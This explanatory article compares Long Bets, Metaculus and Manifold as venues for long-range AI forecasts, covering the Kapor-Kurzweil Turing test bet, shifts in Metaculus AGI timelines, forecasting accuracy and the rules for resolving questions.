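# Long-Range AI Questions on Metaculus and Manifold as Successors to Long Bets

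## What was Long Bets, and what do Metaculus and Manifold do differently?

Long Bets is a public register of predictions and wagers about the distant future. Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly founded it in 2002, and the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, runs it. Two people who disagree about a claim put up equal sums, and the money goes to the winner's charity when the bet comes due. In the first bet on the site, Mitch Kapor and Ray Kurzweil staked $20,000 between them on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029.

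Since about 2020, most public, dated AI forecasts of this kind have been made on two other sites, Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus combines its users' probability estimates into a single forecast. Manifold is a prediction market, run mainly on play money, where users buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. Many of the AI questions on both sites concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do any intellectual task that a person can. Questions on all three sites need resolution criteria, which are written rules for what counts as the event happening and who decides. Resolving a question means declaring its outcome. A charity then receives the money on Long Bets, forecasters receive scores on Metaculus, and traders receive their payout on Manifold.

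### How a Long Bet works

A bet starts as a prediction. Its author pays $50 to publish it under their real name and must explain in writing why the subject matters and why the prediction should come true. Another user can then challenge it with a counter-argument. Under the rules of Long Bets, the predictor may turn a challenger down, and there is no bet until the two agree on stakes and the foundation approves the terms. The period must be at least two years and has no upper limit. Business Insider, which gives the same fee and minimum period, found an unchallenged prediction with nearly a thousand years still to run.

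Each side pays at least $200, in full, at the start. The payment is formally a tax-deductible donation to the foundation, which keeps the site within American gambling law and means that bettors cannot keep their winnings. The stakes go into an investment portfolio called the Farsight Fund. Half of the fund's growth pays for running the service, and the other half accumulates for the winning charity. In *Long Term Bets*, the blogger jefftk calculated that over 30 years, with 2% inflation and a 4% real return, the foundation's half of the growth would come to 41% of the final pot.

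Bets on Long Bets are always at even odds, and one side wins everything. The reason given in the rules is that a win-or-lose outcome forces the parties to write clear terms. But even odds don't show how confident a bettor is, since someone who thinks an event is 95% likely would take the same side as someone who thinks it is 55% likely.

When a bet ends, the two bettors determine the winner if both are alive and agree. Otherwise the foundation decides. It can also choose a substitute charity if the winner has died and the original charity has closed or changed beyond recognition.

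A bet from 2011 illustrates what the public record contains. Keith and Haughey (2011) staked $1,000 on whether the web address of their own bet would still work eleven years later. Jeremy Keith argued that links rot and that eleven years was probably too long. Matthew Haughey replied that his oldest sites were almost 13 years old and their addresses still worked. The page, which is still online, gives both arguments, the names of the two charities and the test for settling the bet. On February 22, 2022, typing the address into a browser had to return a page containing the text of the prediction, with a redirect allowed.

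### Twenty-nine bets in fifteen years

Few people used the site. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the essayist Gwern Branwen counted 29 bets from the launch to February 2017, of which 9 had finished. The 20 still running had $1,041,800 at stake. Of that, $1 million was Warren Buffett's wager with Ted Seides of the investment firm Protégé Partners that an S&P 500 index fund would beat hedge funds over ten years. The other 19 totaled $41,800, and the Kapor–Kurzweil bet made up nearly half of that. By Gwern's account, Buffett and Seides put even their money first into a US Treasury bond and later into shares of Buffett's own company, rather than into the foundation's fund.

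There were more unchallenged predictions, about 207, though Gwern judged many of them expired, vague or silly. Among those whose date had passed, more than three times as many had turned out false as true, so betting against all of them at even odds would have been very profitable. Gwern picked out about 41 predictions that looked profitable to oppose and offered counter-bets, but few or none of the predictors accepted. Publishing a prediction costs $50 and doesn't commit the predictor to accepting a bet.

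Gwern concluded that the foundation should wind Long Bets down, blaming the compulsory even odds, the poor return on money tied up for years, and neglect of a website that had been close to unusable for several years. Gwern was judging the site as a prediction market and a charity fundraiser, but its founders had other aims. In *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, Kelly lists them as making forecasters answerable through a public roster, encouraging long-term thinking, and recording the logic of each prediction. The site's original programmer makes a similar defense in a comment that appears in Gwern's *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, arguing that Buffett was paying for a visible test of two opposed views and that the bet stayed in the news on and off for ten years. This defense seems right for Buffett's bet but is weaker for a site that averaged two bets a year, because a roster makes forecasters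 answerable only if they join it.

The foundation judged bets as they fell due. The Long Now Foundation's *Long Bets 02013 Update* (2013) reports three decisions, on Russia's software industry, American driving and the US presidential election process. Seides conceded to Buffett in May 2017. People still make new bets occasionally. Particle.news' *Avi Loeb Accepts Michael Shermer's $1,000 Long Bets Challenge on Alien Confirmation* describes one that runs to the end of 2030 and requires two of three American scientific bodies to affirm a discovery of alien life or intelligence.

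The site's best chance of another famous AI bet came in 2022. At the end of May, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of claims about AI, offered to bet $100,000 against it. As Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong about*, tell the story, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote five conditions, and Musk would win if AI met at least three of them:

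- watch a film and say accurately what is going on in it;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it, going beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake, and other backers raised the pool to $500,000. Marcus writes in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell had suggested Long Bets as the venue. Kelly, a co-founder of Long Bets, then offered to host the wager beside the Kapor–Kurzweil bet and promised Marcus whatever help he needed to place it there, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk weighed in on artificial general intelligence* (2022). The terms were detailed, but Musk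 did not reply, so under Long Bets' rules there was no bet.

Metaculus had no such obstacle. By mid-June, user Matthew Barnett had posted all five conditions there as questions, and forecasters were giving probabilities for each. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022) concluded that Musk would probably win if he accepted the bet, and that anyone else with $500,000 to spare could take his side and expect a profit.

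### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Anyone can open a Metaculus account, make forecasts, and change them while a question is open. On a yes-or-no question, a user enters a probability. Metaculus combines users' forecasts into a community prediction, which it describes as a median that gives newer forecasts more weight.

The median keeps eccentric answers from moving the result much. Suppose five people forecast 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The average is 27%, while the median is 10% and would stay there if the last person went up to 99%. But if that person is the only one who knows the subject, the best forecast has no effect on the median. *Metaculus and medians* discusses a comment complaining that an expert counts for no more than somebody guessing, because users cannot back a forecast with a larger stake.

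For questions about when something will happen, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates, in effect drawing a curve that is higher where the event seems more likely. OddsReference, a guide to forecasting sites, describes the input as a median with a 25th and a 75th percentile. Metaculus combines the individual curves into one, whose median is the date with half of the probability before it and half after. News reports about Metaculus and AGI usually quote only this date, although the combined curve also shows, for example, the chance that the event comes within five years or not before 2060.

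The far ends of such a curve may be unreliable. In the same 2022 column, Astral Codex Ten read a Metaculus distribution for that year's monkeypox cases as giving a 90% chance of fewer than 400,000 and a 98% chance of fewer than 500 million. The remaining 2% implied an outbreak as large as all the COVID infections recorded up to then. That 2% could reflect a considered view or a few users entering enormous numbers without much thought, and Astral Codex Ten could not say how to find out which. Questions about the date of AGI have the same weakness, and their tails span decades.

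Forecasters on Metaculus put up no money. They earn a score, which the site designed to encourage them to report what they really believe, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*. On the same page, Metaculus insists that it is not a prediction market. The site resolves its own questions and has a resolution council for ambiguous or disputed ones, as Longterm Wiki notes.

### How a Manifold trade moves the price

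*Predicting the future with the power of the internet* explains that Metaculus users state a probability, while traders in a market bet that the true probability is higher or lower than the current one. On Manifold, which is such a market, a YES share pays one unit of the site's currency, mana (M), if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of M0.20 therefore corresponds to a probability of 20%. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* explains that this holds because, if the price were clearly wrong, someone could profit by trading until it was right.

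Manifold traders do not have to wait for somebody to take the other side of a bet, because everyone trades against a pool of shares that the market's creator funds with mana. For example, a simple pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares corresponds to a probability of 50%. One mana buys a pair, one YES and one NO, because exactly one of the two will pay out. A trader who bets M50 on YES adds 50 pairs to the pool, then withdraws YES shares until the number of YES shares multiplied by the number of NO shares is again 10,000. The trader receives about 83 YES shares at an average price of M0.60, leaving 150 NO and about 67 YES shares in the pool. The market's probability is the fraction of the pool's shares that are NO, so it rises to 150 out of 217, or 69%. Manifold uses a more general version of this rule.

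How far a bet moves a Manifold price depends on the size of the pool. With 1,000 shares of each kind, the same M50 would have moved the probability only to about 52%. The price of a thinly funded market may therefore reflect one enthusiastic trader. Prices also get harder to move near the extremes, as CryptoNewz's *Manifold Markets Review (2026)* (2026) points out. In the small pool above, going from 50% to 51% takes about M2, while going from 98% to 99% takes about M295.

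Any Manifold user can create a market, and the creator usually resolves it. A market closes, which ends trading, and then resolves to yes, no, "N/A" or a stated probability. Creators may rely on their own judgment, so they can ask questions that no formal test could settle, but traders are then betting partly on how the creator will interpret events. Manifold can override the creator and resolve a market again, cancel it or void it, according to CryptoSlate's *Manifold Predictions Review*.

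This openness makes it easy to set up a mirror market, which copies a bet made elsewhere so that other people can forecast who will win. One example is Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, which paid out on YES if no more than one of a list of AI milestones had occurred by the end of 2025. One of the two bettors commented that they would very likely lose and that their timelines had been too long.

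New Manifold users receive 1,000 mana (M1,000) free and can buy more, but nobody can convert mana to cash, according to the site's FAQ. Under an older version of the FAQ, users could turn winnings into charitable donations at M100 to the dollar. The company has also experimented with sweepstakes, which offer prizes of real value, but CryptoNewz still classes the site as primarily play money. People disagree about whether play money harms the forecasts. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, argues from an experiment more than twenty years old that it need not.

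### The three compared

| | Long Bets | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | One predictor and one challenger, under true names; other registered users can vote once and comment | Anyone with an account | Anyone with an account |
| Odds | Always even, with no revision | Any probability, or a curve over dates; open to revision | Set by trading; users can buy or sell until the market closes |
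| Stake | At least $200 a side, for charity | A score | Mana |
| Judge | The two bettors if they agree, otherwise the foundation | Metaculus, with a council for disputes | Usually the market's creator; Manifold can overrule |
| Record before the outcome | Names, both arguments, stakes, charities and terms | Resolution criteria, the history of the community prediction, optional comments | The question and its criteria, price history, trades, optional comments |

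Metaculus and Manifold are better than Long Bets for finding out how likely an event is and how opinion has changed. A Long Bets page from 2002 records what two people thought that year. Registered users can also vote on a prediction, but only once, and they can't change their vote.

Long Bets makes its participants more accountable than Metaculus or Manifold does. Bettors use their real names, pay their stakes up front, and must each publish an argument that readers can compare with events years later. Metaculus encourages forecasters to explain their reasoning in the comments, and many do, but a forecast counts equally without an explanation. Neither Metaculus nor Manifold requires real names. Long Bets also provides an institution that will hold the money and settle disputes after the bettors die.

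Manifold has considered filling part of this gap with one-to-one wagers in mana on questions more than a year away. Its design proposal, *Peer bets*, includes AGI among its examples. The site would collect from the loser at resolution and list anyone who failed to pay within a week on a public "Wall of Shame".

No site can make an unwilling opponent bet. In 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that he was wrong. Marcus reports in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that Musk again did not respond. Meanwhile, a reader had opened a prediction market on whether Musk would accept, which put the chance that he would not at 93%.

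## How have Metaculus's AGI dates moved since 2020, and what do the moves show?

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posted by the Metaculus user Anthony (2020), asks when a single system will pass a Turing test, do well on a language-comprehension test and the mathematics part of the SAT, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires one system to assemble a model car, answer expert-level questions in many fields, solve difficult programming problems, and pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to expose the machine.

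The table gives each question's median date as it stood on the day shown. Brackets hold the interquartile range. The combined forecast gives the event a 25% chance of coming before the first date and a 25% chance of coming after the second. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are from Metaculus' question pages, two of them in copies kept by Longterm Wiki as *Metaculus Question* and *Metaculus AGI Question*. Earlier figures come from accounts written at the time: The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*; Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) and *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022); Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), with the comments below it, and *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023); and Rose Hadshar's write-up of a forecasting tournament.

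| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | Leong |
| February 8, 2021 | 2036 (2029–2059) | – | Astral Codex Ten |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | Leong |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| April 12, 2022 | 2036 | – | Leong |
| April 18, 2022 | 2033 | – | Astral Codex Ten |
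| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| March 24, 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 | Leong |
| Probably spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| January 28, 2025 | December 11, 2026 (September 2025–October 2029) | – | Metaculus |
| February 22, 2025 | – | April 4, 2030 (October 2026–April 2038) | Metaculus |
| July 18, 2025 | May 2, 2027 (December 2025–May 2030) | – | Metaculus |
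| August 31, 2025 | April 19, 2027 (January 2026–June 2030) | – | Metaculus |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028–June 2045) | Anthony |
| February 26, 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| March 15, 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 (November 2026–March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029–June 2041) | Metaculus |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 3, 2027 (September 2026–November 2029) | November 8, 2030 (March 2028–October 2036) | Metaculus |
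| December 6, 2026 | – | April 15, 2030 | Metaculus |

Nearly all of the net change came before the summer of 2023. Since then, the median date for general AI has moved only about 18 months earlier, and the median date for weakly general AI has moved about 20 months later.

### Most of the fall came before GPT-4

People often credit the falls to two OpenAI language models, GPT-3 in mid-2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Only the weakly general question was open when GPT-3 came out, and its median fell from 2050 to 2032 by August of that year. But the 2050 median came from only about 20 forecasters, and by October 2021 the median was back up to 2047. If GPT-3 caused the drop, most of the effect had worn off within a year and a half. One reader of Leong's 2022 post wondered whether forecasters had pushed their dates back because OpenAI had not announced a GPT-4.

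The lasting fall in Metaculus's AGI dates began in 2022. To measure how much of it preceded GPT-4, we need the date of The Decoder's article, which compares both medians with those of about a year earlier. The article probably dates from late March or April 2023. It mentions Microsoft researchers' reaction to GPT-4, so it appeared after the model's release on March 14, 2023, and its year-earlier figure of October 2042 fits the weeks just before the weakly general median fell sharply in April 2022. A repost of its opening, Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), is dated July 18.

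The weakly general median moved nearly 17 years earlier, from October 2042 to January 2026. About 14 of those years came by October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the median had already reached 2028. The general median had moved about 17 of its 26 years by the same day. The other nine came during the months when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, so the common account explains about a third of the general median's move and little of the weakly general one's. Epoch AI, a research group, used a Metaculus median of 2039 in a review of AI timelines that was probably written between the two releases. If so, ChatGPT
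 moved the general median only a little, and GPT-4 moved it more.

Astral Codex Ten linked the April 2022 drop to three new systems: DALL-E 2, which generates images; PaLM, a large language model from Google; and Chinchilla, whose developers found a way of training that gave better results from the same computing power. The column still described the drop as puzzling, because these didn't look like bigger advances than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E, yet forecasters had halved the remaining time from 20 years to 10. The median kept falling afterwards. New Savanna's blog post of April 19, *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), later had an update added to its title changing the year to 2029. In May, DeepMind presented Gato, one model trained on hundreds of different tasks, and a team in the tournament that Hadshar describes named it among the systems that had surprised the Metaculus community.

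Part of the April drop may have come from new forecasters rather than changed opinions. A commenter on Leong's 2022 post noted that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. If all 70 newcomers expected earlier dates than everyone already there, the median would have moved to the old group's 38th percentile even if no existing forecaster had changed their mind. The extra weight on newer forecasts would have increased the effect.

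The newcomers arrived at an emotional moment, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, had just written on LessWrong that he expected disaster fairly soon. Many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read that forum. Astral Codex Ten raised concerns about an information cascade, in which people adopt one another's views without adding evidence. The available counts don't distinguish a cascade from a reasonable response to PaLM and Chinchilla, and both could have contributed.

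The timing is less clear on the general question. Gwern, commenting on Leong's 2023 post, saw its median rise throughout 2021 and start falling in about December, before any of the famous models of 2022. Another commenter thought the data too noisy to identify the month. A third fitted a straight line to the medians and found them dropping 5.5 years per calendar year, a rate at which the forecast date would have met the current date on October 9, 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts from 2022 on gave October 31, 2023. The steep fall stopped, so neither extrapolation held. If forecasters could foresee such a fall, they should have moved their dates at once, so a long, steady decline would have been a sign that they were reacting too slowly.

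### Later dates in 2025, earlier ones in 2026

The weakly general median moved ten months later between January and October 2025, but forecasters need not have become more skeptical. The January curve put a 25% chance on dates before September 10, 2025. Once those dates had passed without the event, a forecaster who had learned nothing else would scale the remaining 75% up to 100%. The new median would be the point where the old curve had reached 62.5%, which lies between December 2026 and October 2029, probably in the first half of 2028. The actual median at the end of October was October 2027, earlier than the passing of time alone would suggest, so whatever else forecasters learned that year made them, if anything, slightly more optimistic about the weaker tests.

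The same reasoning doesn't explain the shift in the general question, whose median moved more than three years later between February and October 2025. Even if a tenth of the February forecast's probability had fallen in those eight months, removing it would have moved the median at most about a year and a half later. The upper quartile also moved, from 2038 to 2045. The size of the shift depends on the starting month. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares February 2026 with a year earlier and finds that the 25% and 50% dates had each moved two years later.

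Some of this was probably a response to news. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, cut the estimated chance of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. The fast scenario required the length of task that AI could reliably complete to double every 96 days, much faster than the researcher expected. Metaculus users may have reasoned similarly. The general question also went from 1,499 forecasters in February to about 1,800 in October, enough newcomers to affect the median.

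The 2026 shift to earlier dates came late in the year and happened quickly. On June 20, the general median was still February 2033. By October at the latest, it had moved 27 months earlier, and by December 6 it had moved another seven. The weakly general median moved nearly ten months earlier during the first of these shifts.

Two obvious triggers for the fall don't fit its timing well. The first is a result for Anthropic's Mythos model, published on May 8 by METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the result as 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% reliability, about double the best figure three weeks earlier. Six weeks after METR published it, the general median had hardly moved. The second is a November 10 post by AI Futures, a forecasting group, arguing that an "intelligence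 explosion" will happen in 2027 after all. Metaculus now lists the post among the question's key factors, but most of the fall was over by the time it appeared. The group's mid-year post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), had reported only slightly shorter timelines.

New forecasters can't account for much of the drop either. The general question had about 1,900 forecasters both in June and after the drop, so it's more likely that existing users revised their dates. They need not have been a majority, because recent forecasts get extra weight. Hundreds of people who forecast years ago and never came back are still counted in the 1,900 but have little influence on the median.

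The general question's closing date has also changed. In February 2025 it was December 24, 2199, with 1.7% of the probability beyond that. Metaculus has since moved it to 2080, and by February 26, 2026 the Longterm Wiki copy showed a scale ending in 2079. The earlier cutoff could lower the median if the site dropped the later probability and rescaled the rest, but would have no effect if the site kept that probability as "after 2080". Neither possibility explains the big moves, because the cutoff changed while the median was rising, and the median fell months later. At most, the change made the 2025 rise look slightly smaller.

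### Other forecasters gave later dates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-run questions) and 89 experts made, debated and revised forecasts over four months. One question was almost a copy of Metaculus's general AI question. It kept the two-hour adversarial Turing test, the knowledge test and the programming test but replaced the model car task with the game Montezuma's Revenge. According to Hadshar, the roughly 33 superforecasters who answered had a median of 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The roughly two dozen experts who answered had a median of 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. Metaculus's forecast was 2040 on the day the tournament closed.

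So the superforecasters' date was 20 years later than the Metaculus date, even though their test didn't include robotics. The wording can't explain that gap, because the robotics requirement should have made the Metaculus date later. The gap probably comes from the choice of forecasters. 80,000 Hours argues that Metaculus' AGI forecasters seem unusually interested in AI, while the tournament's superforecasters knew little about it and made predictions about computing power that soon proved wrong. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who had followed AI more closely, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, on a definition that also used an adversarial Turing test. The groups weren't independent, though, because some tournament teams cited the Metaculus medians as a reason for earlier dates.

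One later result counts against the tournament's long timelines. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Both forecasts were much too low, and the superforecasters, who had the later AGI dates, were further off.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel still gives much later dates than Metaculus. In a survey from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median was 2050 among its experts and 2047 among its superforecasters, while the Metaculus general median was around 2032 or 2033. The definition does matter here, because the institute asked about a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five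 times the cost of human labor. 80,000 Hours points out that a system could meet all of Metaculus' criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs. However, Metaculus also requires the system to build a model car, which the institute's definition does not.

The 2050 figure also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the even-odds date would be roughly 2057, judging by the experts' quartiles. But this panel too seems to have expected slow near-term progress. The median expert predicted that the longest METR task length at 80% reliability would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The Mythos result came within 20 minutes of that while the survey was still open.

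Short-run results like these may eventually help choose between the camps. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast bigger benchmark gains for 2025. The link is loose, since someone can expect rapid benchmark gains and still think human-level AI needs something the benchmarks don't measure.

### How accurate has Metaculus been on AI?

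Neither AGI question has resolved, so the best direct evidence of accuracy comes from shorter-range AI questions that have. Metaculus staff members Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred analyzed these in 2023. For 64 yes-or-no questions, they used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The community prediction scored 0.207, and a second Metaculus aggregate that gives more weight to users with good records scored 0.182.

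Even good forecasters get modest scores, such as this 0.207, on hard questions. In a simulation, a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would have scored worse than 0.207 on the same questions nearly a quarter of the time. The community did better on 88 questions about quantities and dates, scoring 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly across the range. These scores average the Brier scores over every possible threshold.

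These averages mix forecasts made years ahead with forecasts made just before the answer, so they overstate how well the site predicts distant events. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Leong's 2023 post, split the scores for yes-or-no questions by how long before resolution the forecast was made. On AI questions the community prediction scored 0.198 at the end, 0.240 six months before and 0.254 a year before. The one-year score is no better than always forecasting 50%. Across all subjects it scored 0.145 a year ahead. Only 13 AI questions had run long enough for the one-year comparison, and the weighted aggregate scored a much better 0.107 on them. This is weak evidence against the community prediction, but there is even less evidence in its favor at the ranges that AGI questions cover, with only one AI question at three years and none at five.

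*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, a 2021 study, found that forecasters were too confident and were surprised in both directions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) calls that study's evidence weak and inconclusive, with a slight hint that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The 2021 study came before the boom in language models, so it is a poor basis for correcting today's dates for bias.

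Sixty-four questions also contain less information than 64 independent ones would. In a later article on method, Metaculus explains that forecasts on the same topic tend to be right or wrong together, and proposes counting 100 identical questions as one. If language models improve faster than forecasters expect, forecasts on dozens of benchmark questions will be wrong for the same reason, which is closer to one mistake than to dozens.

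Several of the forecast AGI dates have passed, which allows a rough check. In March 2023 the weakly general median was about mid-2025, and soon afterwards it was January 2026. The question had not resolved by either date, though disputes over its aging criteria may be part of the reason. These two misses are weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events should come after the median of a good forecast half the time, and forecasts made weeks apart by the same people are practically a single observation. The 2021 forecast may instead prove too late. Forecasters then put half their probability between 2029 and 2059, and the event will come before that range if the latest weakly general median, September 2027, is right.

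In March 2023, a commenter on Leong's post noticed that Metaculus's forecasts were inconsistent. Users expected superintelligence 42.6 months after weakly general AI, but the median dates for weakly general and general AI were about eight years apart. Together, these forecasts implied that superintelligence would arrive years before a system that could pass the general AI question's tests. Medians from separate questions need not add up exactly, and only 357 people have answered the superintelligence question, compared with 1,900 for general AI. By the second half of 2026, the inconsistency had nearly disappeared. Users expected superintelligence 28.1 months after weakly general AI, or around January 2030, which was ten months before the median date for general AI at that time.

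## Can a question be judged fairly years after it was written?

Resolution criteria can go wrong even on short-term questions. Astral Codex Ten describes a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power by a certain date. Under its rules, he counted as out if he was "prevented from fulfilling his duties", so being stuck in an elevator for half an hour might have qualified. Long-range AI questions are harder to write because their writers must choose the tests, judges and sources years before anyone needs them.

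### The Kapor–Kurzweil rules

Kapor and Kurzweil planned for this more carefully than most bettors. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which put a committee of three in charge of their $20,000 bet. Each man sits on the committee or names a replacement, and those two choose a third member with a middle-ground view. If either bettor is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation appoints the person who best represents the position he took in his 2002 essay.

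The committee picks three judges and three human foils, who are people the judges don't know and who take the test alongside the machine. In each trial, every judge interviews all four candidates by text chat for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The foils and the machine all try to seem as human as possible and may invent life stories. The machine must then pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
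- Each judge ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

Kurzweil wins if a machine passes both before the end of 2029.

The ranking test is hard even for a perfect imitation of a person. If the judges could see no difference and ranked the four candidates at random, the machine would have a 9 in 16 chance (56%) of passing each trial. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't set how many the machine must pass. In three trials, a perfect imitation would have about a 92% chance of passing at least once, 59% of passing at least twice, and 18% of passing every time. The committee writes the detailed procedures, so the number of passes it requires could decide the bet.

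Some of the wording has aged too. The judges, foils and committee members must all be humans whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even externally. That condition probably seemed easy to meet in 2002, but a strict reading today might exclude anyone who relies on a chatbot. The bettors can agree to amend a rule, or the committee can amend it if a bettor is unavailable, but only if the rule is inconsistent, unfair, impractical or contrary to Turing's purpose. These grounds are enough to rule out an absurd reading, although "unfair" leaves plenty of room for argument.

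In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, one trader asked how anyone could know that present-day AI would not pass the test. Another replied that nobody seemed to have planned one. A committee member can call for an early test session but has to find the money for it. The foundation doesn't have to hold more than two early sessions before the final one in 2029.

The same traders discussed a study in which participants picked GPT-4.5 as the real person 73% of the time. The conversations lasted five minutes, and one trader who had tried the test had a low opinion of the other participants' skill, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would do in two hours with a careful judge. Another trader pointed out that either man might concede, and argued that no company would ever train a model to lie as well as the bet requires, so Kurzweil would lose under a literal reading of the rules.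 The claim about training seems too strong, since GPT-4.5 got its 73% after being prompted to act human.

### One bet, four forecasts

Questions that mirror the Kapor–Kurzweil bet had quite different odds in the second half of 2025. On Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) stood at 85% on October 30, with 525 forecasters. On Manifold, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in a copy saved in July. A copy of Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* saved in November lists two more mirrors, at 52% and 55%. Saved copies can lag behind live prices, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 25 points or more.

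Different criteria could explain the gap between Manifold and Metaculus, but the difference between the two groups of forecasters seems a better explanation. The Manifold market at 55% has the same title as the Metaculus question, which was 30 points higher. The 60% market pays out on YES only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, so traders have to allow for the chance that the foundation never holds a test. Even so, it had the highest price of the three Manifold markets. Traders also have little reason to correct a price when doing so ties up their mana until 2030.

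Metaculus users were not consistent among themselves either. *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (Metaculus, 2022) had a median of May 10, 2029, and an upper quartile in October 2033. Interpolating between the two gives roughly a 55% chance of a pass before 2030, which is close to Manifold's figures. The criteria may matter more here, because this question is about a high-quality Turing test in general, while the bet has its own pass mark. The Metaculus question also had only 175 forecasters.

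### The olympiad bet

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued about whether an AI could soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, that an AI built before the contest could win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025.

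Yudkowsky and Christiano staked "epistemic credit" instead of money. The amount depended on the ratio between the probabilities they had given to what actually happened. Yudkowsky thought an AI was twice as likely to win gold as Christiano did, so he would gain one bit if an AI won. If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%, a ratio of 1.1. Yudkowsky therefore stood to gain much more than he could lose, but both men thought he was less likely to win.

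Christiano at first proposed that someone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a gold medal. A commenter objected that neither man had put much work into the question and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the proposal to a footnote.

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* let other people bet on the outcome, and attracted about 2,900 traders. It would resolve to yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. This meant the market's creator did not have to judge the mathematics, but the two men had described slightly different events. Christiano's version required an AI built before the olympiad. Yudkowsky had also written of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which could include a system finished in the autumn and tested on July's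 problems.

By early 2025, traders were also arguing about whether results on older contests could count. One trader, AdamK, held that a new model could count if it reached gold on the 2024 problems and OpenAI confirmed it had never seen them. Eric Neyman replied that a model built after the 2024 contest plainly failed the condition. Christiano then told the traders on Manifold that he would judge only on the 2025 olympiad. A separate Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, had a written rule excluding earlier contests.

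Before the 2025 contest, Christiano also posted a long statement on Manifold about how he would decide:

- The AI had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours.
- Only complete solutions would count, with no partial credit.
- A company could not run a hundred systems and report the best one.
- He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.
- If a result was seriously unclear, he would resolve the bet to a probability.

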